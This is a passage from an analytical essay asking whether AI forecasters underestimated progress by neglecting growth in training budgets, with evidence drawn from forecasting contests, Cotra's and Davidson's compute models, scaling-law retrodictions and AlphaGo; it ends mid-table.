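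Superforecasters' long-run doubts also went beyond the growth of compute. When Hadshar put their median inputs into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance of economically transformative AI by 2070, while their own median forecast was 3.75%.

### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, started a forecasting contest in August 2021. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and offered $5,000 in prizes per question. The forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years.

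The best score on MATH when the forecasts were made was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and AI reached about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but slower than predicted on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

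The forecasters were unlucky on MATH. On the day the question closed, Google researchers published the 50.3% score, which came from a language model they had trained further on mathematical text. If they had published it a day later, the forecasts would have looked much better.

Careful forecasters also made this error. Steinhardt paid the specialist group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, and a score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its distribution. Steinhardt himself had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, which he thought too optimistic. AI reached that level three years early.

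The contest also had two questions about how much compute different countries and organisations would use. Steinhardt left them out of his analysis, so the contest doesn't show whether the forecasters who got the benchmark scores wrong had also expected too little compute.

Some forecasters corrected themselves after one big surprise, but others did not. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The actual results were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% in mid-July.

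Steinhardt made a form of the compute error and still forecast well. For MATH, he doubted that anyone would have a larger or better-trained model in time, and allowed only a few percentage points for each possibility. He also forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data, so by the six-operations rule he underestimated training compute. He later guessed that about three-fifths of the year's improvement on MATH came from GPT-4's greater size and better training. His forecast was still about right because he had also expected gains from better methods, and some of those gains never came. On MMLU, where he had named scaling as the main source of progress, his forecast was a little too low.

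### Too much hardware, too little progress

The clearest evidence against the account comes from a tournament on Metaculus that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. It had 111 questions with cash prizes, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Each attracted between 25 and 100 forecasters.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) measured bias by checking where each true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd were unbiased, true values would be spread evenly across the range, and they were when all the questions were combined. But true values tended to fall in the upper part of the range on benchmark questions, which means the crowd underestimated progress, and in the lower part on compute questions, which means it overestimated compute. The crowd also overestimated the number of research papers and, less clearly, economic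 indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

At face value, these forecasters overestimated growth in compute, the opposite of the error the account describes, and still underestimated capabilities. But the compute questions covered measures such as the performance per dollar of the best GPU and the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Neither depends much on what an AI laboratory will pay for one training run. As Prieto notes, most of those supercomputers run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest don't have GPUs.

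The Metaculus result is therefore strong evidence about chips but weak evidence about budgets. Metaculus forecasters were too optimistic about hardware and XPT superforecasters were too pessimistic, yet both groups underestimated benchmark scores, so a mistake about chips can't be the common cause of those underestimates.

An analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus in July 2021 found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The consistent underestimates came later, mostly on language and mathematics benchmarks.

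### Accurate scores and inaccurate revenue

By the end of 2024, forecasters who followed AI closely had become much better at predicting benchmarks. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. They were not a typical group, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

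| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
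| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their largest error, on Cybench, had ordinary causes. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that the organisers had given a starting score of 35% because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Many forecasters also thought that companies would avoid publicizing high hacking scores.

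Forecasters did well on FrontierMath partly because of timing. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, which was already above the median that earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. Respondents who answered after the announcement raised the overall median to 40%. If the survey had closed before the announcement, it would have shown another large underestimate.

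Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August, and the true total at the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. But many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

These forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half but got most benchmark scores roughly right. Over a single year, forecasters can easily be wrong about revenue and still be right about capabilities, because companies had already bought or ordered most of the chips for their 2025 models. Underestimating revenue would make a forecast for 2028 less accurate, because chips bought with the extra revenue would be running by then. The survey had no questions about training compute or capital expenditure, so its results can't show whether respondents would have underestimated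 those too.

The organisers have since launched a 2026 edition, which they can't score until the year is over. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the new edition.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from superforecasters, members of the public, and 339 experts in industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of its questions are still open, but AI has already surpassed several forecasts for the end of 2026.

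In October, one panellist, Benjamin Todd, compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. He reports that AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive-programming problems, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, and AI reached 53% a year early. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters had expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

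Forecasts over much shorter periods also fell behind. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task it can complete with a given success rate, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. When LEAP's eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the round closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the best time horizon had risen by about four-fifths of the increase the panel expected for the year.

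Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Todd notes that the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. He had expected $225 billion for the leading laboratories by the end of the year, a forecast that may well prove too high.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, is an even better example of a forecast that underestimated revenue but not capabilities. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, about 40% less than the roughly $65 billion Anthropic was actually earning then. Yet by Todd's account, events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

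Todd argued in March 2025 that all the main sources of progress, including larger training runs, would keep working through 2028, yet he still underestimated how fast AI would improve. His explanation has little to do with compute. Benchmark scores had started rising faster in 2024, but he wasn't sure that would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that when scores are very low, going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. This is modest evidence, because it is one person's recollection of why he was wrong, and he chose which forecasts to discuss.

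LEAP may eventually make it possible to test whether the individual forecasters who most underestimated compute also expected the least from AI, which nobody has done for the XPT. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert predicted that AI would use 7% of US electricity by 2030, or about 33 of the roughly 470 gigawatts the country uses on average. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, which suggests a world total of very roughly 13 to 19 gigawatts. The median expert therefore expected US consumption in 2030 to be only about twice what all the world's AI chips could draw five years earlier, although OpenAI's capacity had tripled in each of the previous two years. The Forecasting Research Institute already tracks how individual panellists change their answers between rounds. If electricity use does exceed the forecast, it could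 compare each panellist's error on electricity with what they predicted about AI's capabilities.

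## Forecasts that did include growing budgets

If forecasters' main mistake was ignoring growth in spending, people who expected budgets to grow should have made much better forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model is the best test because it includes a growing budget for a single training run, which Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom left out. It still put transformative AI around 2050. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, now considers that about twenty years too late. Transformative AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check the date, but several of the model's inputs now have measured values.

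### How Cotra's model works

Cotra wrote the report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI means software with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, she defined it more precisely as software that would make the economy grow ten times faster.

The model compares the training compute that transformative AI would need with the training compute a developer could afford in each year. The need is the hard part. Cotra's main approach was to assume a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a human brain, and then work out the cost of training it:

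> training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Scaling laws give the number of examples needed to train a network of a given size. The number of seconds per example, or "horizon", is how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Nobody knows the right horizon for transformative AI, and a horizon of one year requires about 30 million times as much compute as a horizon of one second, so Cotra used short, medium and long versions.

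Cotra added three other anchors. One uses the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations at face value. Another uses all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The last limits the network's parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome. She gave the six anchors 90% of the weight and the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of them were far too low, according to Epoch AI's guide to the model. She also cut off the lowest values. She reasoned that if transformative AI needed only the compute used for AlphaStar, a 2019 game-playing program, or even a few orders of magnitude more, some company would probably have built it already, or at least built models with a massive economic impact. The resulting distribution still covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

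What a developer can afford depends on the other inputs:

> affordable effective compute = spending on the largest run × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025 and price-performance to double every 2.5 years after that. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the required compute every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, so efficiency would grow by 22% to 41% a year.

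Cotra assumed that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, then estimated what a company might spend on one in 2040. The leading technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion each and could perhaps borrow half of that, so she reasoned that one might spend hundreds of billions on a project to build transformative AI. The final training run would take between a tenth and a half of that budget, or about $100 billion. To reach that figure by 2040, spending would have to double roughly every two years. Cotra expected growth to slow later and spending to level off at about 1% of US GDP, a ceiling she chose with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind, so the model uses a doubling time of 2.5 years.

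The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of the requirements distribution that a developer can afford by that year. With Cotra's best guesses, this probability is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, gives the model's median as 2052, and Cotra rounded her own median to 2050.

### Two stages of spending

Cotra forecast a training budget that doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 1.3-fold a year, but Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. This difference is hard to reconcile with Alexander's view that Cotra got spending nearly right.

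The praise is fair for the years before 2025. Cotra thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020. Growing from that to her forecast of $1 billion at the end of 2025 takes a 2.2-fold increase each year, a little below the 2.4-fold that Cottier and colleagues measured. The amount she forecast was also about right, or somewhat high. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, cost a little over $300 million by Cottier and colleagues' measure, and perhaps two or three times that by others.

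Cotra's forecast of training compute was even more accurate. Her predicted budget of $1 billion, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. This was partly luck, because she expected developers to spend more than they did and to get less compute for each dollar, and these errors offset each other. But she can hardly have neglected growth in training compute when she predicted it this closely five years ahead.

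After 2025, Cotra's forecast grows more slowly, reaching $4 billion in 2030 and $64 billion in 2040. If the cost of the largest run instead keeps growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $300 million, it will pass $64 billion before the end of 2029. The slowdown Cotra forecast may still come, since growth that fast can't last long, but there was no sign of it in companies' spending plans for 2026 and 2027.

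In August 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to 2040, but wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" after a fall in technology stocks. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that month. According to Hadshar, Cotra also raised her estimate of what a dollar would buy in 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Nvidia's A100 was two to three times better than the chip she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the listed rental price, and developers were keeping their chips busier. Each correction was reasonable, but combined with the original $1 billion, the new figure gives a 2025 training run about eight times larger than Grok 4. Her original forecast had overestimated spending and underestimated compute per dollar, and these errors had been cancelling out until she corrected only the second.

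Some reviewers thought Cotra was too optimistic about spending and chip progress. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* called her figure of $1 billion in 2025 too high and doubted that companies would have such a clear incentive to build a transformative model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued that chips would improve more slowly than she assumed, which would have made her forecast even later. Its other criticism, which has held up better, was that Cotra used single numbers for spending, prices and algorithms, so the final probabilities did not reflect her uncertainty about them.

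### Davidson's extension

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a more elaborate model in 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, it calculates affordable compute from the same three factors as Cotra's model.

The main change is that AI starts to affect how fast those factors grow before it can do everything. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. While developers cross that gap, AI helps design chips and algorithms, which makes AGI arrive sooner. Alexander estimates that this moves AGI from 2053 to 2043. The public version of the model gave about 2040 for AI that can automate the whole economy.

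Davidson also modelled the feedback between progress and investment, which Cotra's fixed doubling time leaves out. In the model, once AI can do about 6% of economic tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential, and spending rises as fast as possible until it reaches trillions of dollars a year. But with the original settings, AI doesn't reach 20% automation until 2036, so the surge in spending comes in the 2030s. The actual surge began in 2023, long before most people would have said that AI could do 6% of the economy's work.

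In the model, the share of the world's computing that goes into the largest training run grows by about 55% a year until the wake-up, up to a ceiling of 10%. It reaches that ceiling around 2029, and training compute then grows by only about 25% a year. A forecast can therefore include growing budgets and still limit their growth just when it matters.

### Crox's corrections

John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). By Epoch AI's figures at the time, training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold. Under Davidson's defaults, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. Crox changed four of the seven settings below.

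| Input | Davidson | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the share of computing used for training | 54.75% | 150% |
| Yearly growth in the share of world output spent on computing | 19% | Unchanged |
| Yearly growth in world output | 3% | Unchanged |
| Yearly growth in the share of resources for hardware research | 1% | 14% |
| Yearly growth in the share of resources for software research | 18% | 140% |
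| Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research inputs | 1.25 | Unchanged |
| Effective compute needed for full automation (FLOP, with 2022 algorithms) | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³² |

The software settings reproduce Epoch AI's estimate because 2.4-fold growth in research inputs, raised to the power of 1.25, gives threefold growth in efficiency.

The last row is based on what AI could already do rather than on trends in compute. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them, so Crox could estimate how much more full automation would need. The 2.5% is a guess informed by tests in which AI matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task, and Crox considered anything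 from 1% to 10% plausible.

| Correction | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

According to Alexander, Epoch AI's numbers alone move the date in Davidson's model to 2030. In Crox's post, they move it only to late 2034, and the rest of the shift comes from the lower requirement. The full correction moves the original date by about 11 years. The growth rates account for about five of those years if Crox corrects them before the requirement, and about three if he corrects them after it. Because the growth rates include algorithmic progress, errors about training compute explain only part of that share.

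Crox set out to correct an underestimate of compute growth and had the right data, but he still underestimated budgets. He expected growth in training compute to slow from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by about 2030 as money became a constraint. He thought companies would be unlikely to spend hundreds of billions of dollars each unless AGI looked very close. He also expected leading models in 2027 to train in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build, and he agreed with a reader who suggested that this estimate was turning out too low.

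### How much of the gap was algorithms

In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander compares growth of 10.7-fold a year in effective compute with the 3.6-fold that he says Cotra and Davidson expected. He attributes the comparison to Crox, although the totals in Crox's own post are 12 and 2.5. The measured 10.7 consists of 3.6-fold growth in training compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. (The two 3.6s are a coincidence.) The forecasters had assumed 1.3-fold growth in efficiency, so algorithms' share of the gap is:

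> ln(3.0 ÷ 1.3) ÷ ln(10.7 ÷ 3.6) = 0.84 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 77%

On these figures, algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the error, and training compute explains the rest. Much of the compute share comes from longer training runs. Alexander lists these as a separate form of spending and says both forecasters ignored them.

The three-quarters figure depends heavily on which numbers one compares. Cotra's model produces growth close to 3.6-fold only in the years before the $1 billion run. After 2025, spending, price-performance and algorithms each grow 1.3-fold, which gives 2.3-fold in total.

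| Expected growth in effective compute per year | Measured growth | Algorithms' share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's figure, 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold (Alexander) | 77% |
| Alexander's figure, 3.6-fold | 15-fold (with Epoch AI's newer fivefold growth in training compute) | 59% |
| Davidson's defaults, 2.5-fold | 12-fold (Crox) | 56% |
| Cotra's path after 2025, 2.3-fold | 15.6-fold (Epoch AI's current rates) | 43% |

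In the last row, spending accounts for half of the gap and chips for about 6%. That row matters most for the 2050 date, because almost all the growth in Cotra's forecast happens after 2025. It is also the least fair, because it compares a 25-year average with a pace that nobody expects to last 25 years. Alexander's row covers the part of the forecast that can already be checked, where the bigger mistake was clearly about algorithms.

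They would be even bigger if efficiency is improving more than threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that several estimates are close to threefold, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds annual improvements of 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her chief source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Using 1.7 unchanged would have removed about 30% of her error on algorithms. The rest came from relying on a study of image classifiers, and she knew of only one other systematic study of algorithmic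 progress.

A less charitable explanation is that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the algorithms input had been higher, because a date in the 2030s would have sounded unreasonable in 2020. This is hard to rule out for any model with so many judgment calls. But she published her spreadsheet, said which inputs were weak and invited readers to change them, which would be odd if she had been adjusting inputs to get a date that sounded reasonable.

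### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Hadshar reran the same model with a budget that hardly grows. She replaced Cotra's inputs with the median forecasts of XPT superforecasters but kept the compute requirement. The median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the probability that it arrives by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%.

The two sets of inputs imply very different training runs in 2050.

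| In 2050 | Cotra, 2020 | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | About $500 billion | About $300 million |
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Algorithmic gain since 2025, before any ceiling | 140- to 5,800-fold | 50,000-fold |

Cotra's budget for 2050 is about 1,700 times larger than the superforecasters'. The chips she forecasts are only seven times more cost-effective than theirs, and the superforecasters are more optimistic than she is about algorithms, although their figure extrapolates a forecast about one old image benchmark. Hadshar found that growth in spending was the largest single cause of the superforecasters' later date. Even with all three inputs at the most aggressive end of the superforecasters' ranges, the median is around 2065.

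This is the best quantitative support for the claim that underestimating budgets can make a predicted date decades later. It doesn't show that the superforecasters reached their own late dates by underestimating budgets. They probably would have rejected other parts of the model, and they gave transformative AI a much lower probability than the model produces even with their inputs.

### Was the brain the weak part?

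Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole approach because he didn't trust the biological anchors and thought researchers would find new methods that made the comparison with brains irrelevant. If he was right, more accurate budgets would only have given Cotra a more precise date for reaching an arbitrary amount of compute.

Alexander replies that the anchors mattered less than they seem to. The very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, and the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the middle. Using only that anchor barely changes the forecast date. He also argues that the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not arrived, and that progress has followed effective compute fairly smoothly.

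The cancellation is weak evidence, though, because an absurdly high estimate and an absurdly low one can average to something that looks sensible even if there is no reason to trust it. Critics also point to the "reasoning" models that appeared from 2024, which improve by using more compute when they answer. Cotra's definition of training compute leaves out much of this. Alexander thinks the effect is too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

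The faster effective compute grows, the less the requirement affects the date. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 2.8 years if effective compute grows 2.3-fold a year, as in Cotra's later path, but by only ten months if it grows 15-fold a year. Crox's lower requirement is 5,000 times smaller than Davidson's, a difference that moves the date by about ten years at the slower pace and three at the faster one. Cotra's slow growth rates therefore made her model far more sensitive to the brain estimate than it would have been with the corrected rates, which also make Alexander's reply much stronger.

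Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, from 2023, avoids brains altogether. It starts from scaling laws for language models. As training compute rises, a model's predictions of text get closer to the best possible ones, and a judge needs to read more of its output to tell it from a person's:

> length of text needed to tell them apart ∝ 1 ÷ (model's error − lowest possible error)

Once that length exceeds the length of a demanding piece of work, such as a scientific paper, the model can in principle do the work as well as the people it imitates. The compute needed to reach that point is a rough upper bound on the requirement, because other ways of doing the work may take less compute than imitating people so closely. The bound assumes that the scaling laws hold far beyond the training runs used to fit them, and the forecaster still has to choose how long the text should be.

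Although it changes the compute requirement, the Direct Approach still uses forecasts of spending, price-performance and algorithmic progress to produce a date, as Cotra did. A forecaster who expects budgets to stay flat will therefore get a late date from either model.

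## Whether the right compute figures would have predicted the milestones

Retrodiction works only for milestones that AI has already passed, unlike the one in Cotra's model. The test is to give an imaginary forecaster the true training compute for every future year, but only the methods and results published by the date of the forecast, and see whether the forecaster predicts the milestone at the right time. If so, and the same method predicts too late a date when compute grows at the pace of Moore's law, then the wrong compute path made the forecast late.

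This test gives the forecaster the right compute figures, which are the easy part of the forecast. Genewein and colleagues think growth in compute can be extrapolated fairly well, but that it is hard to work out what the compute will achieve.

### From compute to error to score

Predicting a language model milestone from compute takes two steps. One formula converts compute into the model's error, and another converts that error into a score on a task.

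Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known version of the first formula in January 2020:

> error ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

The error measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, and it falls as the model gives more probability to the correct token. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute reduces the error by only 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute (2²⁰). That increase would take less than nine years if compute grows fivefold a year, but 40 years if it doubles every two years.

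The formula assumes that developers divide their compute sensibly between making the model larger and training it on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla at DeepMind, revised Kaplan's advice on this in 2022, and their formula treats size and data separately:

> error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became, because text is never perfectly predictable. By this formula, OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's error with about a third of the compute if it had trained a smaller model on more text.

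The second step usually relies on an S-shaped curve. Since error falls steadily with compute, forecasters often combine the two steps and write the curve directly in terms of compute:

> score = chance + (1 − chance) ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log compute))

Weak models score no better than chance, stronger ones improve quickly, and the best ones level off near the top. The forecaster estimates a and b from existing models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites David Owen's 2024 study for the finding that benchmark scores roughly follow such a curve, both against compute and against time. A forecast would be most useful before models reach the steep part of the curve, but the paper also cites Owen for the finding that later scores are especially hard to predict at that stage.

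### Predicting GPT-4's exam score

Suppose a forecaster in July 2022 wants to predict how well GPT-4 will do on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Published scores and enough detail to calculate training compute are available for three large models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
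| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ | 67.5% |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.3% |

Somebody now tells the forecaster that GPT-4 will take 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster who expected Moore's law to apply from PaLM onward would have guessed about 3.4 × 10²⁴. The table below gives the predictions from S-curves fitted to the three models, first using compute alone and then using the error that Hoffmann's formula gives for each model. (The second version assumes that GPT-4's developers balance size and data well.)

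| What the curve uses | With GPT-4's true compute | With Moore's law from PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 89% | 76% |
| Error, by Hoffmann's formula | 97% | 89% |

GPT-4 actually scored 86.4%, and Hypermind's forecasters had expected 72.5%.

The first row fits the compute-neglect account. The true compute gives almost the right answer, and Moore's law gives an answer close to the forecasters' predictions. But the second row gives almost the right answer with the wrong compute. Chinchilla had nearly matched PaLM with a quarter of the compute, so a forecaster who took this result seriously could have expected a big improvement from better-balanced training alone. With the true compute, the second row's method overshoots, partly because its curve rises to 100% even though some MMLU questions have faulty answers.

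Neither row is very reliable. If the estimate of GPT-4's compute is wrong by a factor of three, the 89% could be anything from 82% to 94%. Dropping GPT-3 from the fit lowers the 89% to 72%. A curve with two unknowns can be made to fit almost any three data points, and once the answer is known, it's easy to choose the version that comes closest to it.

### AlphaGo's hardware

An earlier attempt to separate the effects of hardware and better methods concerned the game of Go. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games. Some experts had thought this was a decade away, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier Go programs. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that much of the jump in playing strength came from the number of chips AlphaGo used.

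DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes. The smallest version used 48 CPUs and one GPU and had an Elo rating of around 2200, only slightly higher than Crazy Stone's. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and was rated well over 3000. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should win about three-quarters of their games, and one rated 800 points higher should win 99%. More hardware had taken the same program from amateur to professional strength. For the match against Fan Hui, DeepMind used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Most earlier programs had run on a few dozen CPUs at most.

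Brundage then forecast how strong AlphaGo would be in its coming match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. DeepMind's tests had given the program two seconds per move, while the match would allow about five minutes, enough for 150 times as much calculation. He extended the line through DeepMind's results and estimated that hardware and thinking time alone would give AlphaGo a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in March 2016, and DeepMind later rated that version at about 3,740. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

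The prediction was quite good, but DeepMind also improved the program between the two matches, as Brundage had expected. So nobody can tell from the result how much of the extra strength came from hardware.

The compute in this example also isn't training compute, because Brundage was counting the chips AlphaGo used while playing. The case shows that forecasters can overlook a company's willingness to buy hardware, but it provides little evidence about the cost of training.

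A bigger difficulty is that the line came from DeepMind's own paper. A forecaster in 2014 who knew that a Go program would soon run on 176 GPUs couldn't have drawn that line, because AlphaGo's networks didn't exist yet. The GPUs also helped a lot only with the right program. Facebook's program used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine version of AlphaGo that DeepMind compared with its rivals, and played like a strong amateur. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Facebook's program had far fewer CPUs.

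Even without the line, a forecaster could have suspected that money could help. Brundage reports that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before the match generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Coulom's forecast of a decade might have been about right if only small teams with small computers had kept working on Go.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

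Language models offer a cleaner test because researchers had scaling laws before the milestones arrived, though most people didn't use them. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that many readers scoffed at the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 as a colossal waste that had produced moderate gains. Half a year later, researchers said the result had been obvious from extrapolation. In the original 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admits to having been surprised too. Many people had expected diminishing returns at GPT-3's size. Someone who held that view in 2019 could have known GPT-3's exact compute and still predicted an unimpressive model.

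Lukas Finnveden did the extrapolation later in 2020, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. OpenAI had reported scores for GPT-3 and seven smaller models on benchmarks in 11 categories. Finnveden plotted these scores against each model's error rather than its size, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed. Plotting against size would have made the small models look too good and understated the benefit of scaling. Finnveden then fitted both straight lines and S-curves, and used Kaplan's formulas to estimate how much compute it would take to reach each level of error.

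He concluded that near-perfect scores across the benchmarks would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost around $1 billion at the prices of the time. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times had been enough, and thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times would be. Kaplan's paper contained two slightly different sets of constants, and switching between them changed the compute estimates by a factor of two to five.

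Finnveden's post gives amounts of compute instead of dates, so it's easy to try different compute paths.

| Growth over GPT-3's compute | Year reached at fivefold growth | Year reached at Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2024 | 2040 |
| 100,000-fold | 2027 | 2053 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2028 | 2060 |

With this method, a wrong compute path puts the forecast off by 16 to 32 years, whereas the choice of constants changes it by one year at the faster pace and up to about five at the slower one.

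The method also held up fairly well against later models. In a 2022 follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden found that PaLM was right on the trend on average, but below it in three categories, including question answering. He was a little disappointed, because two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the trend.

A commenter on the follow-up extended the curves by eye and estimated that performance requiring 10²⁷ FLOP under Kaplan's formulas would require only 10²⁵ under Hoffmann's, which had been published shortly before. If so, a forecaster with perfect compute figures and the best formula of 2020 would have overestimated the compute needed a hundredfold. If compute grew fivefold a year, the predicted date would have been almost three years too late.

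In 2023 Finnveden switched to Hoffmann's formula and added GPT-4. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he had been using.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Compared with the extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
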